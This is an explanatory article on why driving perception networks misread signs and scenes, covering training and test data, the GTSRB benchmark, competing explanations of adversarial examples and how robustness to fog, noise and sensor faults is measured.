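# Why driving perception systems misread traffic situations, and how incomplete datasets limit training and testing

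## What a driving perception system recognises and how it learns

A driving perception system is the car software that turns sensor data into a description of the road, including which signs apply, where other road users are and how far the free lane extends. Driver-assistance systems use this description to warn or brake, and automated vehicles use it to steer. Production cars have used cameras to read speed limit signs since 2008. Developers now mostly produce the description with neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that developers fit to recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand. The output of a network trained this way can change when the image changes in a way that a human driver would ignore, and the recorded examples never contain every situation in which the car will have to act.

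### One camera frame at a junction

For example, a car's forward camera might capture a frame as the car approaches a junction. A stop sign stands on the right with a cyclist waiting beside it. A school bus has stopped on the far side with its lights flashing, and a row of cones closes the right-hand lane.

The narrowest task is classification, in which the network receives an image already cropped to one object, such as a traffic sign, and picks a label for it from a fixed list. In detection, the network receives the whole frame and returns a list of objects, each with a class, a box and a confidence value. With several cameras or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), the box becomes three-dimensional and gives the object's distance from the bumper. A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier because it can also miss a cyclist, report one who isn't there, or put a correctly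 classified cyclist in the wrong place.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which suits things without a box-like shape, such as drivable road surface. A colour frame of 1360 by 1024 pixels holds about 4.2 million values, and segmenting it into 20 classes produces nearly 28 million scores. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that there are far too many possible functions from inputs to outputs of this size to analyse exhaustively.

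Recognising a situation is harder to define, because it can't be read from any single object. A detector can correctly label the bus and the car can still do the wrong thing if the system misses that children are getting off and that the law in many places requires traffic to stop. The cones matter because together they close a lane. A developing collision shows only in how the cyclist's position changes across successive frames. Situation labels therefore depend on relations between objects, on traffic rules and on the sequence of images, and detectors are often inconsistent from one image to the next. Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector may report an object only sporadically over a short video in which little changes, which causes problems for the tracking software that receives its output.

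### Modular systems, end-to-end networks and vision-language models

In a modular system, separate components do this work in sequence. The perception component passes the objects and lanes it detects to a prediction component, which estimates where each road user will go, and a planner then chooses a path. Engineers can inspect what each component passes on and trace a missed stop back to a misread sign. But each hand-over discards information (a box labelled "pedestrian" no longer records that the person is looking at a phone), and errors accumulate along the chain.

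An end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor data into a driving path. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) sort such systems into families in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. Some, such as UniAD, keep recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning inside the network. Others drop explicit perception tasks. Another family uses vision-language models, which are networks trained on images together with text. The newest of these turn camera images into a trajectory and can explain the choice in words. Two of them, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1, combine a fast reactive mode with slower step-by-step reasoning for rare or complex scenes.

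A system's architecture determines what an evaluator can check. If a system outputs no sign label, only the car's path shows whether the network took the sign into account. In a modular system, a wrong label does not always lead to a wrong action. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different one that also requires stopping, and the car stops as it should.

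Vision-language models may help with situations that nobody labelled, because their training text covers far more than any list of classes, but older open models recognise traffic signs poorly without further training. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million sign images in 454 categories from around the world and tested three such models (CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA). Accuracy was between about 7% and 18% without further training, and between 94% and 96% after training on the sign images. These models date from 2021 to 2023, so current models may score higher without further training, but the results show how much of the performance came from the labelled examples.

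### From pixels to a class

The sign classifier is the simplest case of what all these networks do, and its mathematics is short. A crop of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 6,912 numbers, the input vector $x$. A network with parameters $\theta$ computes one score per class from it,

$$z = f_\theta(x), \qquad z = (z_1, \dots, z_K),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive values that add up to one:

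$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The margin is the difference between the two highest scores, $m = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$. The highest softmax value is $e^m$ times the second highest.

Suppose a network gives a crop the scores 5.0 for "60 km/h limit", 4.2 for "80 km/h limit" and −1.0 for "priority road". The softmax values are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.002, and the margin between the top two scores is 0.8. Dirt on the lens then lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.4. These changes are small, but the scores are now 4.5 and 4.6, so the network answers "80 km/h limit". The margin is measured in units of score, so it can't by itself show how many pixels have to change, or by how much, to alter the answer. That depends on how steeply the scores vary with the input, and for neural networks the slope can be very steep in some directions.

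Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading 0.69 as a 69% chance of being right. Softmax divides a total of one among the listed classes, so a sign that belongs to none of them still receives a label, possibly with a value near one. Even for signs on the list, neural networks' confidence values typically match their actual accuracy poorly until developers correct the values in a separate calibration step.

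### Training, testing and the shared distribution

To train the classifier, developers collect $N$ images $x_i$, attach the correct label $y_i$ to each, and let an optimiser search for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i).$$

The loss for one image is near zero when the correct class has a softmax value near one, and grows without limit as that value approaches zero. The optimiser takes a small batch of images, computes how the loss changes with each parameter, adjusts all parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Every image counts equally, so the standard loss penalises mistaking a person for road surface no more than mistaking a bus for a truck, unless developers add weights for severity.

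A network can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, so developers divide the labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's parameters and the validation set to choose between designs and settings. They leave the test set unused until the end, when they use it to measure accuracy. The sets must be independent of one another. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the network can score well by memorising. A team that tests several versions on the test set and keeps the best one has used that set for tuning, so it no longer provides an independent measure of accuracy.

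Suppose the split is clean. Test accuracy then estimates how often the network is right on images from the distribution that produced the test set. To carry the figure over to the road, one has to assume

$$P_{\text{training}} = P_{\text{test}} = P_{\text{road}},$$

with each image an independent draw from that one fixed distribution. No driving dataset meets this condition exactly. Recording drives favour some streets, seasons and hours, cameras age, and traffic itself changes. When $P_{\text{road}}$ differs from $P_{\text{test}}$, the accuracy figure remains true of the test set and stops being evidence about the road.

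### How an input can change

A perturbation is any change to the input that does not change the correct answer. The mildest kind is random noise, which is chance variation in individual pixels, such as the grain in a camera image at night. Random noise is a type of corruption, meaning a perturbation that occurs without an attacker. Low sun that washes out the face of a sign is also a corruption, but it is more structured because whole regions of the image change together.

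An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses, within some limit on its size or area, to make the network answer wrongly. On the road, this might be a few stickers whose shape and position an attacker has computed for one particular stop sign. Random noise pushes the network's scores in different directions, and the pushes largely cancel, whereas the attacker chooses every pixel change to close the margin between the correct answer's score and a wrong one's.

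In an early case study, *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested the robustness of two traffic sign classifiers with 99.0% and 97.4% accuracy. Under random Gaussian noise, at least 93.9% of the images that each network had classified correctly stayed correct. The testers then searched for the most damaging change to each image, allowing every pixel's value to change within a small bound. Under this test, the less accurate network still classified about half of the images correctly, and the more accurate one virtually none. Because the networks also differed in structure and input resolution, the result doesn't show that more accurate networks are generally less robust, but it does show that robustness can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

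Distribution shift concerns the stream of inputs rather than any single image. Abrecht and colleagues give the arrival of electric scooters as an example. Many detection datasets contain no scooter riders, so a detector would generally label them pedestrians, even though the image may be perfectly sharp. Shift and corruption can also coincide, as when a network trained only on clear weather is used in a foggy valley.

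### The operational design domain, the long tail and completeness

A driving system is designed for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition, from the engineering body SAE's standard J3016, includes weather, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features. A motorway assistant that fails on a mountain track, for example, has failed outside its ODD. The ODD determines what the training and test data have to represent, but only roughly, because a description such as "urban, daytime, light rain" covers a practically endless variety of images.

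Within any ODD, some situations are far more common than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation and each occurs once per 100,000 km on average. A car would then meet one of them every 100 km on average, or every few days in daily use. But a recording drive of 10,000 km would have less than a 10% chance of containing any particular kind ($1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$) and would miss about 905 of the 1,000 on average. These many rare situations are called the long tail. They affect safety more than average accuracy, because a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one.

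Completeness describes whether a dataset is good enough for its purpose. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, treats data as complete when they effectively cover the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and the plausible perturbations, and include all required labels and metadata. A dataset without night images is incomplete for a car that will drive at night but may be complete for one that won't. The European AI Act, cited in *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) in the text adopted in March 2024, similarly requires data to be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended use. Coverage is a narrower idea, the share of items on a written list that the data contain. A dataset can cover its whole list and still be incomplete if the list omits something relevant,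 such as electric scooters.

### What the German traffic sign benchmark measured

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is the best-known test in the field. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) built it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, then dropped every class with fewer than nine usable signs and kept 30 images per sign, which left 51,840 images in 43 classes. They put all images of one physical sign in the same set, so neighbouring video frames could not end up in both the training and test data. At 30 images per sign, the 12,630 test images show only about 421 different signs.

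In the 2011 competition, a committee of convolutional networks (networks that slide small learned filters across the image) classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. Human participants averaged 98.84%, and the best reached 99.22%. The top entry on GTSRB's public leaderboard, *Results*, has reached 99.71%.

*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reports that the winning network made only 68 errors, and that the correct class had the second-highest score in over 80% of them. This ranking does not show how close the top two scores were. More than 15% of the total error came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in frames so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly vanished. People rarely have difficulty with this sign because no other has its shape.

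Because of how its makers built it, the benchmark contains no night driving or foreign signs. They also excluded classes with few examples, which left out rare signs. Germany has far more signs than the benchmark's 43 classes cover. Sielemann and colleagues rendered synthetic images of 211 German classes, some of them introduced only in 2020. A classifier with 43 outputs cannot correctly identify any of the other 168.

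Even on the 43 familiar classes, a network trained on GTSRB can be much less accurate on images from other datasets. Sielemann and colleagues trained a modern network on GTSRB and measured 99.9% accuracy on the benchmark's own held-out images. On their rendered images of the same classes, accuracy was 89.4% with one rendering engine and 87.4% with another, and on CATERED, an older simulated dataset, it was 77.1%. Part of that drop may come from the artificial look of the pictures, and CATERED is hard in any case, since a network trained on it reached only 86.1% on CATERED's own test images. But a network trained on the rendered images scored 98.3% on the real photographs, and if the artificial look were the main obstacle, one would expect transfer to suffer in both directions. The German photographs probably cover a narrower range of appearances than the rendered images do.

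Traffic signs also differ between countries, which makes them harder to recognise. *TSCLIP* (2024) compares ten regional datasets, which include stop signs lettered in local languages, such as those of Iran, India and Russia, and no-overtaking signs with distinct patterns in China and America. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of these differences by removing all German images from the training data and testing 19 models on the German benchmark GTSRB. Accuracy ranged from 90% to 95%, which is respectable for a country absent from training, but the error rate was still at least nine times that of the 2011 winner. The comparison is loose, since these models had to choose among many more categories.

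The worldwide dataset also restores some of the rare sign categories that GTSRB had removed. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, correctly classified 92.6% of all test images, but only 83.8% of those in categories with fewer than 40 test images and 87.7% of crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the size at which a distant sign first appears. CLIP, the best model overall, dropped much less, from 95.3% on all images to 92.9% in the rare categories and 93.1% on the small crops.

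## Why a small change in the input can flip the answer

Tests by Berghoff and colleagues showed that a small, deliberately chosen change can defeat a sign classifier that copes well with random noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that researchers have known about this behaviour for more than a decade and still disagree about its cause. Proposed explanations include the way networks add up their inputs, patterns in the training data that people can't see, the geometry of inputs with thousands of values, and the huge range of images that a network accepts as one class. More than one may be right. These explanations matter to someone building a perception system mainly because they imply different things about how much adding data would help.

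Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten everyday classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs of many kinds of object.

### Many small changes that add up

A digital image usually stores each colour value in 256 steps, from 0 to 255, and discards finer differences. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that a sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer for two images whose colour values all differ by less than one step, and they show why even a very simple classifier may give different ones.

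Take a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs. The margin between the correct class and its closest rival is then also a weighted sum,

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b,$$

and the answer is right as long as $m(x)$ is positive. Suppose an attacker may change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $e$. The most damaging choice lowers every input that has a positive weight by $e$ and raises every input that has a negative weight by $e$. All the changes then push the margin the same way, and it falls by

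$$e \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

The limit on how much each input can change is the same for any image size, but a larger image has more inputs whose changes add to the score. In a large image, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has 3,072 inputs (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and the margin is 0.3. An attacker can change each input by up to two steps out of 255. If the attacker uses the full two steps and picks the sign of each change to lower the margin, the margin falls by 3,072 × 0.02 × 2/255, or about 0.48. This takes it from 0.3 to −0.18 and flips the answer. About 1.25 steps per input would be enough to bring the margin to zero. If the signs of the two-step changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel,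 and the typical shift is only √3,072 × 0.02 × 2/255, or about 0.009, which is 3% of the margin.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close. Many use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values on unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and designers choose such components because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an image, its gradient there (the slope of the loss with respect to each input) should reveal the most damaging change in one calculation:

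$$\eta = e \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the training loss for image $x$ with correct label $y$. This is the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25 on a scale from no ink to full ink, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of that size are easy to see, though the digits stay legible. On one ImageNet photograph, a change of 0.007 per value, equal to the smallest step in the stored image, was enough to change the label.

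The success of such a crude method supports the linear explanation, but later measurements contradict its central assumption. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every region along a straight line between two images. If the network were linear around an image, the image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the line between them crossed many regions, typically moderately more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of tests, the median ratio was 1.36, and about a quarter of the lines to adversarial images crossed no more regions than the random lines did.

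Crossing many regions weakens the linearity explanation mainly if the slope differs between them, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that it does. When they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, the average error was more than 250%. The line also crossed up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist adversarial examples than in ordinary ones. These more robust networks were thus more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that linearity causes the weakness.

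The argument about adding up small changes still holds despite this evidence, because it only requires that many small changes push the margin the same way. An attacker can follow a changing slope by taking a small step, recalculating the gradient and stepping again. This method, called projected gradient descent, works better than the single step, and Salvatore and colleagues treat its success as evidence against the original form of the linear explanation.

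The linear explanation also does not account for why margins are so small compared with the weights. In the illustration, a margin of 3 would easily have prevented the flip. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, penalised large weights when training small MNIST networks and then attacked the networks. The penalty clearly affected the networks' confidence on altered digits but had no consistent effect on their accuracy. This is only an indirect test, since penalising weights makes them smaller without necessarily making the network less linear.

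### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Another explanation starts from the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

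$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. For example, a faint pixel texture might appear slightly more often on one type of sign than on another. Ordinary training rewards a network for using this texture just as it rewards using the digits on the sign, because both lower the average loss.

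To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked one of the ten classes at random, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and stored the altered image under the new label. An image that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "truck". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

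The new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%. Since the visible content of the training images was almost unrelated to their labels, the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

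A harder version of the experiment made the visible content misleading by labeling every image with the next class in the list instead of a random one, so all dogs carried the same wrong label. A network that relied on what people see would give clean dog images that wrong label too. The trained network gave clean images their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. When the researchers made the perturbations with a network already trained to resist attacks, the true label fell to 5.8% and the shifted label rose to 65.5%. Perturbations that fool a robust network evidently don't add the same hidden patterns to the image.

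The researchers also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network's internal representations of the two matched. Ordinary training on the adjusted images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. For perturbations of length up to 0.25 (the square root of the summed squared changes), it was about 48%, compared with 4.5% after training on the original data. Both robust accuracies are estimates made with strong attacks. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the data.

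This explanation also accounts for transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

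Critics have narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh showed that the randomly relabelled images still carry a small amount of information in robust features, so part of the 63.3% may come from there. That information can't explain the result with shifted labels, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about clean images, so some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features at all. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore particular patterns, because in their measurements such networks accept a much narrower range of images overall.

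### Errors under noise and errors close by

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the gap between random and chosen changes is roughly what one should expect from a network that makes occasional mistakes on noisy images. If so, the gap need not mean that the network has hidden weak points that ordinary testing can't detect.

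Their argument begins with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, as in the linear classifier above. The length of the weight vector is $\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, and the distance from the image to the boundary is

$$d = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input. The margin changes by a weighted sum of these random values, which is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert w \rVert$. The classifier errs when this change is more negative than $-m(x)$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rate under noise is

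$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-m(x)}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

In the earlier illustration, $\lVert w \rVert$ is 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.11, so the boundary is 0.3/1.11, or about 0.27, from the original image. For an error rate of 0.1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.001)$ is −3.09, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.27/3.09, or about 0.088, which is 22 steps out of 255 on each input. A typical noisy image lies $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or about 4.9, from the original, 18 times as far as the nearest adversarial example. A chosen change of just over 1.25 steps per input always makes the classifier misclassify the image, which the much larger random noise does only once in a thousand tries.

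For a flat boundary and a 0.1% error rate, the ratio between the two distances is $\sqrt{n}/3.09$, so it grows with the size of the image. It would be about 27 for the 48 by 48 sign crop described earlier and about 660 for a full camera frame with 4.2 million values. Even if the error rate under the same noise fell a thousandfold, from one in a thousand to one in a million, the boundary would be only about 1.5 times as far away.

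Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a repeated gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts, but the agreement was looser for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph, the classifier gave 0.1% of the noisy versions a particular wrong label. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

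Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. Suppose a network errs on a share $\mu$, below one half, of the versions of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of those noisy versions then lie within a distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. However, the theorem applies to the noisy versions, and an attacker usually starts from the clean image.

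Even in a toy geometry problem, a small change in the input can flip a network's answer. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to decide whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, a standard ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A gradient search that stayed on the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

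This happens because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere, and all its errors sit in a single cap around one pole, as far as possible from the other points. In 500 dimensions, that cap still reaches almost to the equator, and the average point on the sphere is only about 0.1 from the cap. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on this average distance for any classifier with a given error rate on this dataset, and the networks they trained came close to it. On the spheres, moving errors much farther away therefore requires a far lower error rate.

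Photographs don't fill a sphere evenly, and Gilmer and colleagues found that their bound doesn't carry over to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry therefore doesn't make it inevitable that image classifiers are as fragile as they are. Ilyas and colleagues make a related objection, that Ford's account takes the error rate under noise as given without explaining where those errors come from.

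The link to noise also doesn't extend to every corruption. In Ford's tests, training against adversarial examples improved accuracy under noise and blur, but reduced it from about 85% to 55% under the most severe contrast corruption, with a similar loss under fog. Even a barely visible change can matter if it was absent from the training data. An ImageNet network trained with noise classified 57% of heavily noisy images correctly, but only 10% of the JPEG-compressed versions of such images, although the compression artefacts weren't chosen to cause errors.

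### A class that accepts almost any image

Salvatore and colleagues, in a preprint from March 2026, ask how large a part of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that it assigns to $c$ with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p_c(x) > 0.9 \,\},$$

where $D$ is the number of input values and $p_c$ is the softmax value for the class. To sample this set, they start from an image of pure random noise, change it in small steps that raise the value for the class, and stop when it passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and measure in how many directions the resulting images vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

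$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and $D$ if it is spread equally over all of them.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072. Real photographs of a single class had a dimension of about 10 on the same measure, and about 20 on another measure based on distances between neighbouring images. For an ImageNet network, the dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The sampled images looked like noise, but the network confidently labelled them as classes such as "cat".

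A set of images that extends in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every point. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues treat the set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among the $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid contains the term $(D-d)/6$, because the image has to change only in the directions that the ellipsoid doesn't cover. With 3,072 inputs, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. If every class fills the space like this, a photograph of a dog is never far from an image the network would classify as a cat.

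The researchers repeated the measurement on CLIP, an older vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a text. They collected images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", although real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for simple phrases. The dimension was again very high, at over 135,000 out of 150,528. It was just as high for a string of random letters, which describes no image. Training on a wide range of images and text had evidently not narrowed the set of inputs that CLIP matches to a phrase.

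If high dimension causes fragility, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension. The researchers tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from zero to above 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension fell, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks, and the distance from random noise to the set grew. In a few classes with especially low dimension, some sampled images became recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

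Dimension and robustness change together, even though none of the networks' developers trained them to reduce dimension. This correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Training against adversarial examples, the most common way to make robust networks, could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A direct test would train networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without showing them adversarial examples, and then attack them.

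The measurement method may also account for part of the correlation. Even when they classify a photograph correctly, robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more, so a 90% threshold is much stricter for the robust ones. The sampling also starts from random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network reaches 90% after a few small steps, the final image is still mostly its starting noise, and the measured dimension will be high. The dimension and the distance from noise are therefore not independent evidence. The comparison with people uses only photographs, so it probably understates the range of images they accept as cats, which also includes drawings and grainy pictures.

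### What the explanations imply about more data

Under the linear explanation, more ordinary training images help only if they change how strongly the network responds to changes in its input. Adding random noise to the training images does little, because it rarely shifts an image in the direction that causes errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks with two kinds of random noise and measured error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% without noise. Training on adversarial examples helped much more.

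If non-robust features are the cause, more data from the same source could raise ordinary accuracy but leave the system just as fragile, because those features would still predict the labels. Images from other cameras or countries might help where the features no longer predict the labels. This is an inference, because the relabelling experiments didn't vary the source of the images.

The geometric explanation gives more reason to expect that extra images would help, provided they reduce errors, but the number needed may be very large. On the two spheres, a network whose form suited the task learned a perfect boundary from an unlimited supply of new points. When trained on one million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong and adversarial examples still existed. The German traffic sign benchmark's test set, with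 12,630 images, is far too small to reveal error rates that low.

According to the dimensional explanation, extra data help only if they teach the network to accept fewer images. Salvatore and colleagues suggest this is why adding artificially generated images improves robust training, which in theory can need many more examples than ordinary training.

None of the experiments behind these four explanations used driving data. Most of the networks classified digits or photographs with at most 3,072 input values. The ImageNet images had about 150,000, which is still far fewer than a camera frame has. Traffic signs, unlike cats and dogs, have a few fixed designs that people made easy to tell apart. Sign classifiers can still be fragile, but the tests by Berghoff and colleagues don't show which explanation applies.

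## Measuring how recognition degrades under noise, weather and sensor faults

A developer can measure how fragile a network is without knowing why. The usual method comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which damaged test images in controlled ways and counted the extra errors that trained image classifiers made. Researchers have since applied the method to object detectors, lidar and, in 2026, a full-size car on a public street.

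### Choosing perturbations and severity levels

The operational design domain (ODD) determines which conditions to test. A car that will drive in a northern city all year should be tested in snow, fog, low sun and darkness, and with dirt on the lens. Sensor faults should be tested in any climate. A camera can stop producing an image, a lidar can lose some of its beams, and two working sensors can drift out of alignment.

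Each perturbation needs several levels of severity, preferably defined by something measurable. In fog, a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of the light from an object at distance $d$ reaches the camera, where $\beta$ describes how dense the fog is. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, which consists of street photographs with computed fog at $\beta$ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At these densities, 78%, 61% and 37% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera. Such values are much easier to compare with fog on the road than a simulator setting such as "67% fog density".

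The next step is to check that people can still read the altered images, because a perturbation must leave the correct answer unchanged. A simple way is to show the images to several people who haven't seen the originals. If none of them can read a speed limit through the fog, a wrong answer from the network doesn't show that it is fragile. Those images belong in a separate test of whether the car detects poor visibility and slows down.

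The tester then runs the finished network on the clean images and on every altered copy, and reports the results for each class and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the test corruptions, because the score should indicate how well a network performs on corruptions that weren't in its training data. They provide a few extra corruption types for tuning.

### Scores and what they average out

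A classifier can be scored by its accuracy, but a detector needs a measure that also counts missed objects and false alarms. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more objects but usually reports more false boxes. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes.

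Michaelis and colleagues average the score $P_{c,s}$ over $N_c$ corruption types and $N_s$ severities to get the mean performance under corruption, then divide by the clean score to get the relative performance:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{\text{sum of all } P_{c,s}}{N_c \times N_s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector has an average precision of 60 on clean images and the following scores in fog:

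| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 54 | 48 | 40 | 30 | 18 |
| Share of clean score | 90% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 30% |

The mean is 38, so the relative performance is 63%. That figure doesn't show the worst case, in which the detector keeps only 30% of its clean score. The mean also weights every severity equally, although light fog may be far more common in the ODD than dense fog.

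An average over classes can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose ten classes have the same clean score, and in fog nine of them keep 80% of it while cyclists keep only 10%. The average is still 73% of the clean score. Some published figures leave out most classes. For KITTI-C, a corrupted version of an older driving dataset, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports scores only for cars.

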